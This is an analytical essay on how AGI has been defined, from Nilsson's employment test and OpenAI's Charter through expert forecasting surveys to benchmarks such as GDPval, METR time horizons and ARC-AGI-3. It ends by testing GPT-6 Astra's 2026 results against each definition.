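Humans collectively do all economically important jobs, but no individual does. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) suggests running the employment test with an agreed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial truck licence. It concedes that probably no single person could pass a long list of these exams, but argues that many unusually able people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine that learns quickly and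 never sleeps might not need that long. Using exams would also turn the employment test back into a benchmark, with the familiar problem that a licence exam covers much less than the job does.

Nilsson made two refinements that later definitions often lack. First, machines need only be able to automate the jobs, whether or not employers use them, partly because many jobs would disappear anyway, as making buggy whips had. Second, he argued for building "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than assembling special-purpose programs.

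Nilsson's article also set a threshold by saying that human-level AI would imply that machines could automate "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted this as the "pragmatic goal" of a roadmap for the whole AGI community, because they thought a finer measure was practically impossible at that stage. Goertzel was one of the twelve co-authors. A standard based on most paid work was therefore in print about a decade before OpenAI existed, and the researchers who popularised the term AGI had endorsed it.

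### OpenAI's Charter, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018 to state the principles behind its mission, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the wording has stayed the same since at least March 2019.

"Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that a person has to steer at every step, but it leaves unclear how much help is too much. Even human employees have managers who set their goals and check their results. A system that takes a one-page brief on Monday and delivers a finished report on Friday seems highly autonomous. It is less clear whether the system still qualifies if an expert then has to spend an afternoon finding the errors in the report.

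Read literally, the plural "systems" would allow a thousand specialised programs that each do one job, which is the arrangement Nilsson argued against. OpenAI presumably didn't mean that, since it was defining artificial *general* intelligence, but the definition doesn't require a system to learn or to do many jobs.

OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to "outperform humans," which is a higher standard than Nilsson's acceptable performance. A machine exactly as good as the average worker in every occupation would pass Nilsson's test but fail OpenAI's. But the Charter doesn't say whether the humans are average employees, the best in the profession or whoever would otherwise get the job. It also doesn't say whether better means more accurate, faster or cheaper. A system that drafts slightly better contracts than a lawyer at a hundred times the fee outperforms the lawyer on quality but would never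 get the work.

The Charter's phrase "economically valuable work" does not exclude physical labour, so on a plain reading roofing and nursing count. It is less clear whether unpaid work counts, such as a parent's care for a child, which economic statistics leave out even though they include a nanny's wages for the same care. The Charter also does not fix a date, so the relevant work could be the work people did in 2018 or the work they do in the year someone claims to have reached AGI.

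A contract needs a more precise definition of AGI than a mission statement does, so OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a figure of about $100 billion in profits.

### Most of what?

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on how "most" is interpreted, even if everyone agrees on the rest of the definition. An economy of 100 people might have 50 clerks who each earn $40,000 a year, 20 engineers who each earn $150,000 and 30 care workers who each earn $30,000. Together, the clerks would earn $2 million, the engineers $3 million and the care workers $0.9 million, for a total of $5.9 million.

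| The system outperforms | Share of workers | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers only | 20% | 51% |
| Clerks only | 50% | 34% |
| Clerks and care workers | 80% | 49% |
| Engineers and clerks | 70% | 85% |

A system that outperforms only the engineers does most of the work by wages, even though it fails to match four in five workers. A system that outperforms the clerks and the care workers does most of the work by headcount but falls just short by wages. A system that outperforms only the clerks fails by both measures. The clerks are exactly half of the workers, so outperforming one care worker as well would be enough to pass by headcount.

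Counting tasks gives a third answer. Suppose a system can do only 60 percent of each worker's tasks. It can do most of the tasks in the economy, but it can't take over any job, because every job includes tasks it can't do.

"Economically valuable" probably implies weighting tasks by wages, a rough measure of what buyers will pay for. But this weighting makes the threshold easiest to reach through a few well-paid occupations. AI companies have put a lot of effort into software engineering, which is well paid and which their own staff understand, so a company could meet a wage-weighted definition while its system still couldn't do most people's jobs.

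### The definitions in expert surveys

Researchers who ask experts when AGI will arrive have to write such definitions down, and small differences in wording have moved the answers by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 about two milestones. The first, high-level machine intelligence, arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labour, arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. For both, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is an advantage.

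Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

A gap of 69 years is very hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation. Earlier rounds showed the same pattern. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers that placed full automation 122 years away and high-level machine intelligence about 45 years away.

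Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have forecast adoption despite the instructions. Only the tasks question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people of the obstacles. Whatever the cause, the respondents weren't selling anything, and changing one noun still moved the forecast for AGI by more than a working lifetime.

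The dates are now mainly of historical interest. The same respondents expected machines to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, less than three years after the survey, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

The share of tasks a definition requires matters as much as the kind of work it names. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked conference attendees in 2018 what share of paid human tasks machines could feasibly do. The median answers were 21.5 percent at the time, 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. The median forecast was 25 years for 90 percent of tasks and 50 years for 99 percent. On these forecasts, a definition that required "most" tasks would be met between 2023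 and 2028, while one that required nearly all of them would not be met until 2068.

The most careful recent wording is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in "every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation;
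- running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

If a professional would charge $200 for a piece of work, the system may cost up to $1,000. This limit is looser than Grace and colleagues' wording, which requires the machine to be cheaper than the human. The comparison with human performance is much stricter than anything in the Charter. Because the definition says "every", a system that fails at marriage counselling is not AGI even if it beats the top tenth of programmers, lawyers and accountants.

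The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80 percent and, assuming that it happens, gave 2050 as the median year. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave the same probability and 2047. Because the median year assumes that AGI arrives, the experts' answers imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 percent), rather than even odds. A footnote to the same post describes AGI as a system that beats "top" human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is yet another standard.

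| Definition | Unit | Human comparison | Threshold | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, 2005 | Jobs and paid tasks | Acceptable performance | Most paid tasks | None |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Economically valuable work | "Humans" | Most | None |
| High-level machine intelligence | Tasks | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than people |
| Full automation of labour | Occupations | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper than people |
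| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Non-physical tasks within occupations | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of tasks in every occupation | Five times human cost |

### Testing a system on real work

OpenAI has tried to measure economically valuable work with a benchmark called GDPval. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total wages, keeping only those in which at least 60 percent of the tasks are digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, nurses and software developers, earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

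Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The average task takes an expert seven hours. To score a model, other experts in the same occupation compare two unlabelled deliverables, one from a person and one from a model, and choose the better one. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average, so they have graded only a subset of 220 tasks this way.

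The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, gives a figure of 70.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 set a new record in April 2026.

These percentages can mislead. A model that wins 40 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 40 has a "win or tie" rate of 60 percent, even though it wins no more often than it loses. The expert judgments are also noisy, since two experts agree on only 71 percent of comparisons. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A high average can also hide a serious failure rate. An accountant who does better work than a colleague on seven tasks out of ten could still be fired for errors on the other three.

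For its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives models the same tasks with a command line and web access, compares their outputs blind in pairs and converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with 1,890 points, ahead of GPT-5.5. An Elo rating compares a model only with others in the pool, so without people in the pool it can't show that a model outperforms people, which is what the Charter requires.

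TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI published no GDPval score when it launched the model in September 2026. OpenAI did report 41.4 percent on AutomationBench and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, two other tests of work on a computer. The launch therefore lacked a result from the company's test that most closely matches its own definition of AGI, but this doesn't show that Astra did badly. Expert grading is slow and expensive, and a GDPval score would do little to advertise a new model when models already beat people on the test most of the time.

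GDPval gives the model fully specified tasks and one attempt at each. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real life people often have to work out what the task is, and they found that models did worse with less context. The tasks also exclude anything that depends on talking to colleagues, using a company's private software or knowing things nobody has written down. The estimates of time and money saved assume that an expert reviews the model's output and redoes the work if necessary, which falls short of "highly autonomous".

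Testing whole projects captures some of what single deliverables leave out. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures the automation of remote work using an index of whole freelance projects built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks is a co-author, so the group behind the ten-domain AGI Score also works on task-based tests. Projects are harder than their parts because errors accumulate. If a system gets each of a project's eight stages right 90 percent of the time, it completes all eight without an error only 43 percent of the time (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43), unless it notices and repairs its mistakes. Freelance projects are unusual, though, because the client has already decided what to buy and described it to a stranger, and few office jobs are so clearly defined in advance.

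METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures length directly. Its testers record how long software tasks take skilled people, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. A simple curve of this kind is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β (beta) controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With invented values of h = 12 hours and β = 1, the model has a 50 percent chance of completing a 12-hour task and an 80 percent chance of completing a 3-hour one. Its chance reaches 99 percent only when a task would take a person about seven minutes or less. A model with a headline horizon of 12 hours can therefore have a practical limit of seven minutes,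 and which figure is relevant depends on how serious a failure would be.

The hours measure how long a task takes a human. A model with a 3-hour horizon may take ten minutes or all night to finish a 3-hour task. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The institute's median expert had predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year and had put even odds on an 8-hour horizon by 2030. After that jump the 2030 date looks late. But all the tasks are software tasks, which suit current models unusually well because it is clear whether a program runs. A longer horizon in software doesn't establish how well models would do other work, such as a paralegal's.

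Each of these tests covers only a sample of work, and generalizing from it to "most economically valuable work" is a large step. In GDPval's expert-graded subset, each occupation has five tasks, so one task can shift an occupation's score by 20 percentage points. Slashdot's *AI Can Technically Perform 12% of US Labor Market's Wage Value* reports a simulation by researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which $1.2 trillion is 11.7 percent of all US wages. That implies total wages of about $10 trillion. GDPval's occupations, at $3 trillion, would then account for less than a third of wages, and some of the tasks in those occupations aren't digital. A system could therefore win every comparison without showing that it meets the Charter's definition, as measured by wages.

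### Objections

Physical work is the most obvious omission. GDPval leaves it out and so does the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, even though Nilsson had dishwashers and roofers in mind. The usual defence is that lifting things isn't a sign of intelligence, since a paralysed lawyer can be an excellent lawyer. This justifies ignoring motors and grip strength, but physical jobs also require perception and planning. Foresight Institute notes that cleaning houses includes everything in the "coffee test", in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen and so has to find the coffee. A definition meant to cover only office work can say "non-physical", as the Forecasting Research Institute's does. The Charter has no such exclusion, so a claim to have met it has to cover physical jobs or show that the rest add up to "most" without them.

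Another difficulty is that the list of jobs changes, partly because of automation. David Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* reports that agriculture employed 41 percent of US workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, so a machine that could do all farm work would have covered far fewer jobs in 2000. Autor also argues that automation raises the value of the tasks that only people can do, which can make a wage-weighted threshold harder to reach as a system approaches it. In the 100-person economy, suppose the system that outperforms the engineers drives their pay down from $150,000 to $100,000. Engineering then falls from 51 to 41 percent of wages, and the system no longer counts as doing most of the work, although it is as capable as before.

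Fixing the list at a particular date solves this, and the Forecasting Research Institute partly does so by comparing systems with 2025 performance. But a fixed list becomes outdated. If a definition were based on the jobs of 1900, farming would make up about two-fifths of the total, so a system could get most of the way to a majority by doing work that few people now do.

Some critics prefer to look at actual changes in employment. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that economic definitions are indeterminate without evidence that AI has substituted for labour. Such evidence can take a long time to appear. Patwardhan and colleagues test models directly because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. The simulation that Slashdot describes found visible disruption in only 2.2 percent of wage value, although AI could technically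 do work worth 11.7 percent. Employment can also rise when machines take over part of a job. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* recalls that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers, who counted fewer notes and spent more time with customers.

Nilsson's distinction between being able to automate a job and actually automating it still seems right for a definition of AGI, because a shortage of customers doesn't make a machine less capable. However, it makes the definition rely heavily on tests of capability. A trial in which a system did a range of real jobs for several months would be better evidence than a sample of deliverables or a national employment survey.

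The most basic disagreement is whether economic value has anything to do with intelligence. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, argues in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the Charter's definition contains "a value judgement", since what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She asks why that judgement should set the threshold for general intelligence. Few people do pure mathematics for a living, for example, so a machine that could prove any theorem would gain almost nothing on a wage-weighted scale, while one that did routine invoicing would gain a good deal.

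Defenders can answer that jobs are varied enough for the difference not to matter, since a system able to do most of them would need language, planning, judgement and some understanding of people. They can also say that the Charter was written to guide a company through a large change in society, and that for this purpose a system's effect on work matters more than the nature of its mind. The second answer is better, but anyone who gives it concedes Johnson's point. The first works only if a single system does all the jobs. "Computer" was once a job title, and calculating machines eliminated the job without being intelligent. Enough machines of that kind, each built for one occupation, could in principle do most of the work in an economy. Nilsson had excluded this possibility by asking for a system that people could teach to do any job, but the Charter has no equivalent condition.

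## Why do some researchers define AGI by the ability to learn?

A system can pass an exam or do a job because its developers prepared it for that task, so neither result shows whether it could learn something they hadn't foreseen. Some researchers think "general intelligence" ought to mean that ability. In their 2007 preface, Goertzel and Pennachin already required an AGI to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created, among other conditions. A learning-based definition makes this the only condition.

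### How developers can buy skill

The best-known version comes from François Chollet, then at Google. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can give a program as much skill as they like at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. His extreme case is a lookup table that lists an enormous number of situations in a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program would find the most similar recorded one and copy its move. With enough recordings it would play superbly, but it would be useless at any other game.

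OpenAI Five, for example, trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Skill is better evidence of a general ability to learn in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can presumably learn many other things. A machine may have reached the same level by a method that doesn't carry over to other tasks. Chollet uses this difference to answer the complaint that critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. In his view, researchers who took chess as the goal had confused intelligence with one of its products.

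An employer may not care whether a system can learn new tasks. Chollet accepts that performance on a task is a good measure when that task is all anyone wants from the system. It becomes an inadequate measure when the job changes, or when a company calls the system general because it does well on a list of jobs it was trained for.

### Skill in proportion to preparation

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far it had to go beyond that experience. In simplified form:

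$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of} \left[ \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} \right]$$

Priors are relevant knowledge the system starts with. Experience is relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how much the final solution differs from anything the system could have taken directly from its practice or built-in knowledge. The full formula also gives more weight to tasks that people value more and allows for the chance that learning fails.

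Suppose, with invented figures, that two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. The first needs experience of 0.3, so it scores (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1. The second needs experience of 3.9, so it scores (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 3.9), or 0.1. Both would get the same mark on an exam. A third system, with the finished solution built in, has a generalization difficulty of zero and so scores zero, however well it performs.

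Chollet defines all three of these quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly for a real system. Legg and Hutter's measure is impossible to compute for the same reason. They wanted a single scale covering every computable environment, but Chollet thinks researchers can sensibly assess only the range of tasks relevant to people. He considers human ability broad but still specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, for example, but much worse at finding the longest.

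The 2019 paper treats general intelligence as a matter of degree and sets no threshold for AGI. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop in 2024, later set one by requiring an AGI to be able to "acquire any skill a human can" using no more resources than a person would need. "Any skill" is a very high standard, and "a human" is as vague as "humans" in OpenAI's Charter.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about Chollet's definition, questions whether intelligence in the everyday sense is just learning efficiency, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. This seems right, since someone who picks up card games quickly may have worse legal judgement than a colleague who learned the law slowly. Chollet claimed only that his definition would be useful for research, not that it was the one true definition.

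### From coloured grids to unexplained games

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no words and rely only on knowledge that infants are thought to have, such as the fact that objects persist and can be inside one another. This keeps priors roughly equal between people and machines, and the small number of examples limits experience.

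AI systems did poorly on the puzzles for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition with 913 teams solved about 20 percent of them by brute-force search. OpenAI's o3 model scored much higher in late 2024, and in March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent. By November 2026 the leading commercial models were scoring above 90 percent.

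Some of that skill probably came from heavy training on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that a developer can have a model generate new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times over. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the number-to-colour code from the ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test.

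ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and come with no explanation of the controls, the rules or what counts as winning. The model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win. It has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels build on what it learned in earlier ones.

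The scoring rewards learning from little experience. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the people who finished it, divides that by the number the model took, and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human median gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Time spent thinking between moves doesn't affect the score.

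ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games refers to people collectively. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

The scoring also leaves out half of the denominator in Chollet's formula, because counting actions measures a model's experience within a game but not the knowledge it started with. ARC Prize tries to control for this by keeping most of the games private and making them unlike the public ones. A developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general type, and no one could tell from the score alone.

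### One model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Semafor reports that Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two best results for a single model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

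The difference was the harness. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other, the Provider Adapter, used OpenAI's own features for long conversations. It preserved the model's private reasoning between requests and summarised older material when the conversation grew too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
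|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 37-point gap is between the best run of each kind. With reasoning effort set to "max" for both, the gap is 36 points, and at "low" it is 80. Even at "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter, well above its best result with the standard harness. Astra's score depended much more on what it could carry over from one move to the next than on how much it reasoned at each move.

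OpenAI had made this argument in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of long histories, so the model had to keep working out the game again. Retaining the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now labels and reports both kinds of result.

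The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same harness features in OpenAI's July test but scored only 38.3 percent, although on a different set of games. With the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in two months. But comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent would overstate the model's improvement, because part of the gain came from the software around it.

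No test can measure a model on its own, because some software has to decide what the model sees at each turn. A more useful distinction is whether that software, called a harness, contains knowledge about the task. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game, but the score stayed at 0 on a further game. The harness supplied strategies that suited some games, which in Chollet's terms are priors that someone else provided. A general memory feature, such as the one OpenAI uses in both the Provider Adapter and ChatGPT, does not supply such strategies. The Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people, because the human testers also remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next.

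ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. That requirement is reasonable if AGI is defined as a model, but odd if AGI is defined as a product, since customers never use the model without its memory. Anyone who claims that "Astra" learns as efficiently as people needs to say which harness it used.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its "max" setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and averaged 51.7 percent fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, but acknowledges that Astra has passed human parity on this measure. The run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 each, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they solved.

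ARC Prize nevertheless writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and had warned at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people have to learn. Each game is also a separate test, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a system accumulates skill over months. Other companies have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* gives GPT-6.2 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72. These systems apparently used their companies' own context features, since GPT-6's entry there matches its Provider Adapter score. Skill at the older puzzles doesn't guarantee success at the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 on ARC-AGI-3.

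ARC Prize has kept its definition of AGI and changed only the test, as Legg and Hutter recommended. A sceptic could still say that it moves the goalposts too, since it is already considering what a harder test should measure. The drawback of changing only the test is that a high score can never prove that a system is AGI, because there is always another kind of skill to try. The July dispute suggests that low scores also need careful interpretation.

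### An artificial scientist

Michael Timothy Bennett, of the Australian National University, also bases his definition on learning. In *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), he compares definitions of intelligence, settles on adaptation, and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". He regards the amount of data and energy that systems need as the current bottlenecks, so, like Chollet, he cares about how efficiently they learn.

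Science is an attractive standard because developers cannot train a system on discoveries that nobody has made. It also tests more than an unfamiliar game does, since a scientist has to decide which questions are worth asking. The best objection is that most people are not scientists, so a standard that requires scientific ability excludes most of the people whose intelligence the term was meant to describe. Bennett's defenders can answer that AGI need not mean an average person, but they would then have to specify how much scientific ability is enough. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but someone else had posed the problem. Whether that counts as doing science depends on whether the definition includes choosing the questions.

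### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv would drop the term AGI. Their 2026 paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, instead proposes a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure such a system by how quickly it learns new skills.

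Some researchers define AGI by the ability to learn mainly because they believe human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, seems good at chess only because other people are worse, and an ordinary computer program can beat him. They also argue that because resources are limited, a system that specializes in one kind of task will usually beat one that spreads its capacity over many. They think different AIs should handle protein folding and laundry. They object to Chollet's definition, the closest to their own, because he calls human intelligence general "in a limited sense", which they consider a contradiction.

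Demis Hassabis, with Elon Musk's agreement, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right, but the word "general" can be useful without meaning "universal", as it is when we call a hospital general even though it doesn't treat every organism. Chollet's version avoids the problem by defining a system as general relative to the range of things people do, which doesn't require claiming that brains can learn everything.

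The proposed replacement is also at least as broad as what it replaces, because a system that could learn to beat people at *any* human task would be general in the sense most people intend. Its limit on non-human tasks depends on "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave undefined, so it has much the same gap as "economically valuable" in OpenAI's Charter. Speed also differs from Chollet's efficiency. A program that plays ten million games against itself overnight learns quickly but needs far more experience than any person, so it could do well on the proposed measure and badly on Chollet's.

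## Why can one system meet one definition and fail another?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good system for comparing the definitions. OpenAI and outside testers have published dozens of results for it, and OpenAI's president said at the launch that the AGI era had begun. A week later the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared those results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing. The society noted that no test is generally accepted, and that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions.

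### Astra's scores

Most of the scores below come from OpenAI's launch page, which also lists results for rival models. The lower ARC-AGI-3 figure is from ARC Prize. The time horizon comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's November measurements.

| Bears mainly on | Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-based definitions | FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
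| | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96.0% | 95.3% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Task-based definitions | OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| | Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 55.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 57.9% | 55.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| | AutomationBench | 41.4% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
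| | OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 40.9% | 34.7% (Claude Fable 5) |
| | METR time horizon | About a work week | – |
| Learning-based definitions | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |

OpenAI reports the highest score at any level of reasoning effort, so the scores in Astra's column may come from different settings. The OSWorld figure includes partial credit and covers only the tasks that work offline. A model that completes seven of a task's ten parts can score 70 percent, even though a customer who needed all ten may have nothing to use.

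Even the ranking of models depends on the choice of tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranks GPT-6 Astra first on this index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, though the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 now lead it. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which OpenAI's own page also reports, GPT-6 Astra scores 61.2, below three Claude models, including Fable 5.1 with 65.7. Neither index includes a human baseline or a threshold for AGI, and adding these would create more room for disagreement.

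The time horizon is the least certain figure in the table. Faisal doesn't give the success rate behind "about a work week", and the horizon depends heavily on that rate. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, gives 12 hours at 50 percent reliability but only 70 minutes, about a tenth as long, at 80 percent. Those figures may describe an older model, since Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave the same 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

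METR warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new set includes much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human completion times are estimates.

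### The verdicts

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's 2024 version: a set of tests, 8% better than most people | Probably | An agreed list of tests |
| Competent AGI, in Levels of AGI | Unknown | Comparison with skilled adults across many tasks |
| AGI Score of 100% | Probably not | Scores in all ten domains |
| Above the median adult in ten faculties | Unknown | A human sample and many of the tests |
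| OpenAI's Charter | Not shown | Physical work and long, unsupervised jobs |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Almost certainly not | Comparison with top professionals in each occupation |
| ARC Prize: any skill a human can learn, as efficiently | Not shown | Learning outside short games |

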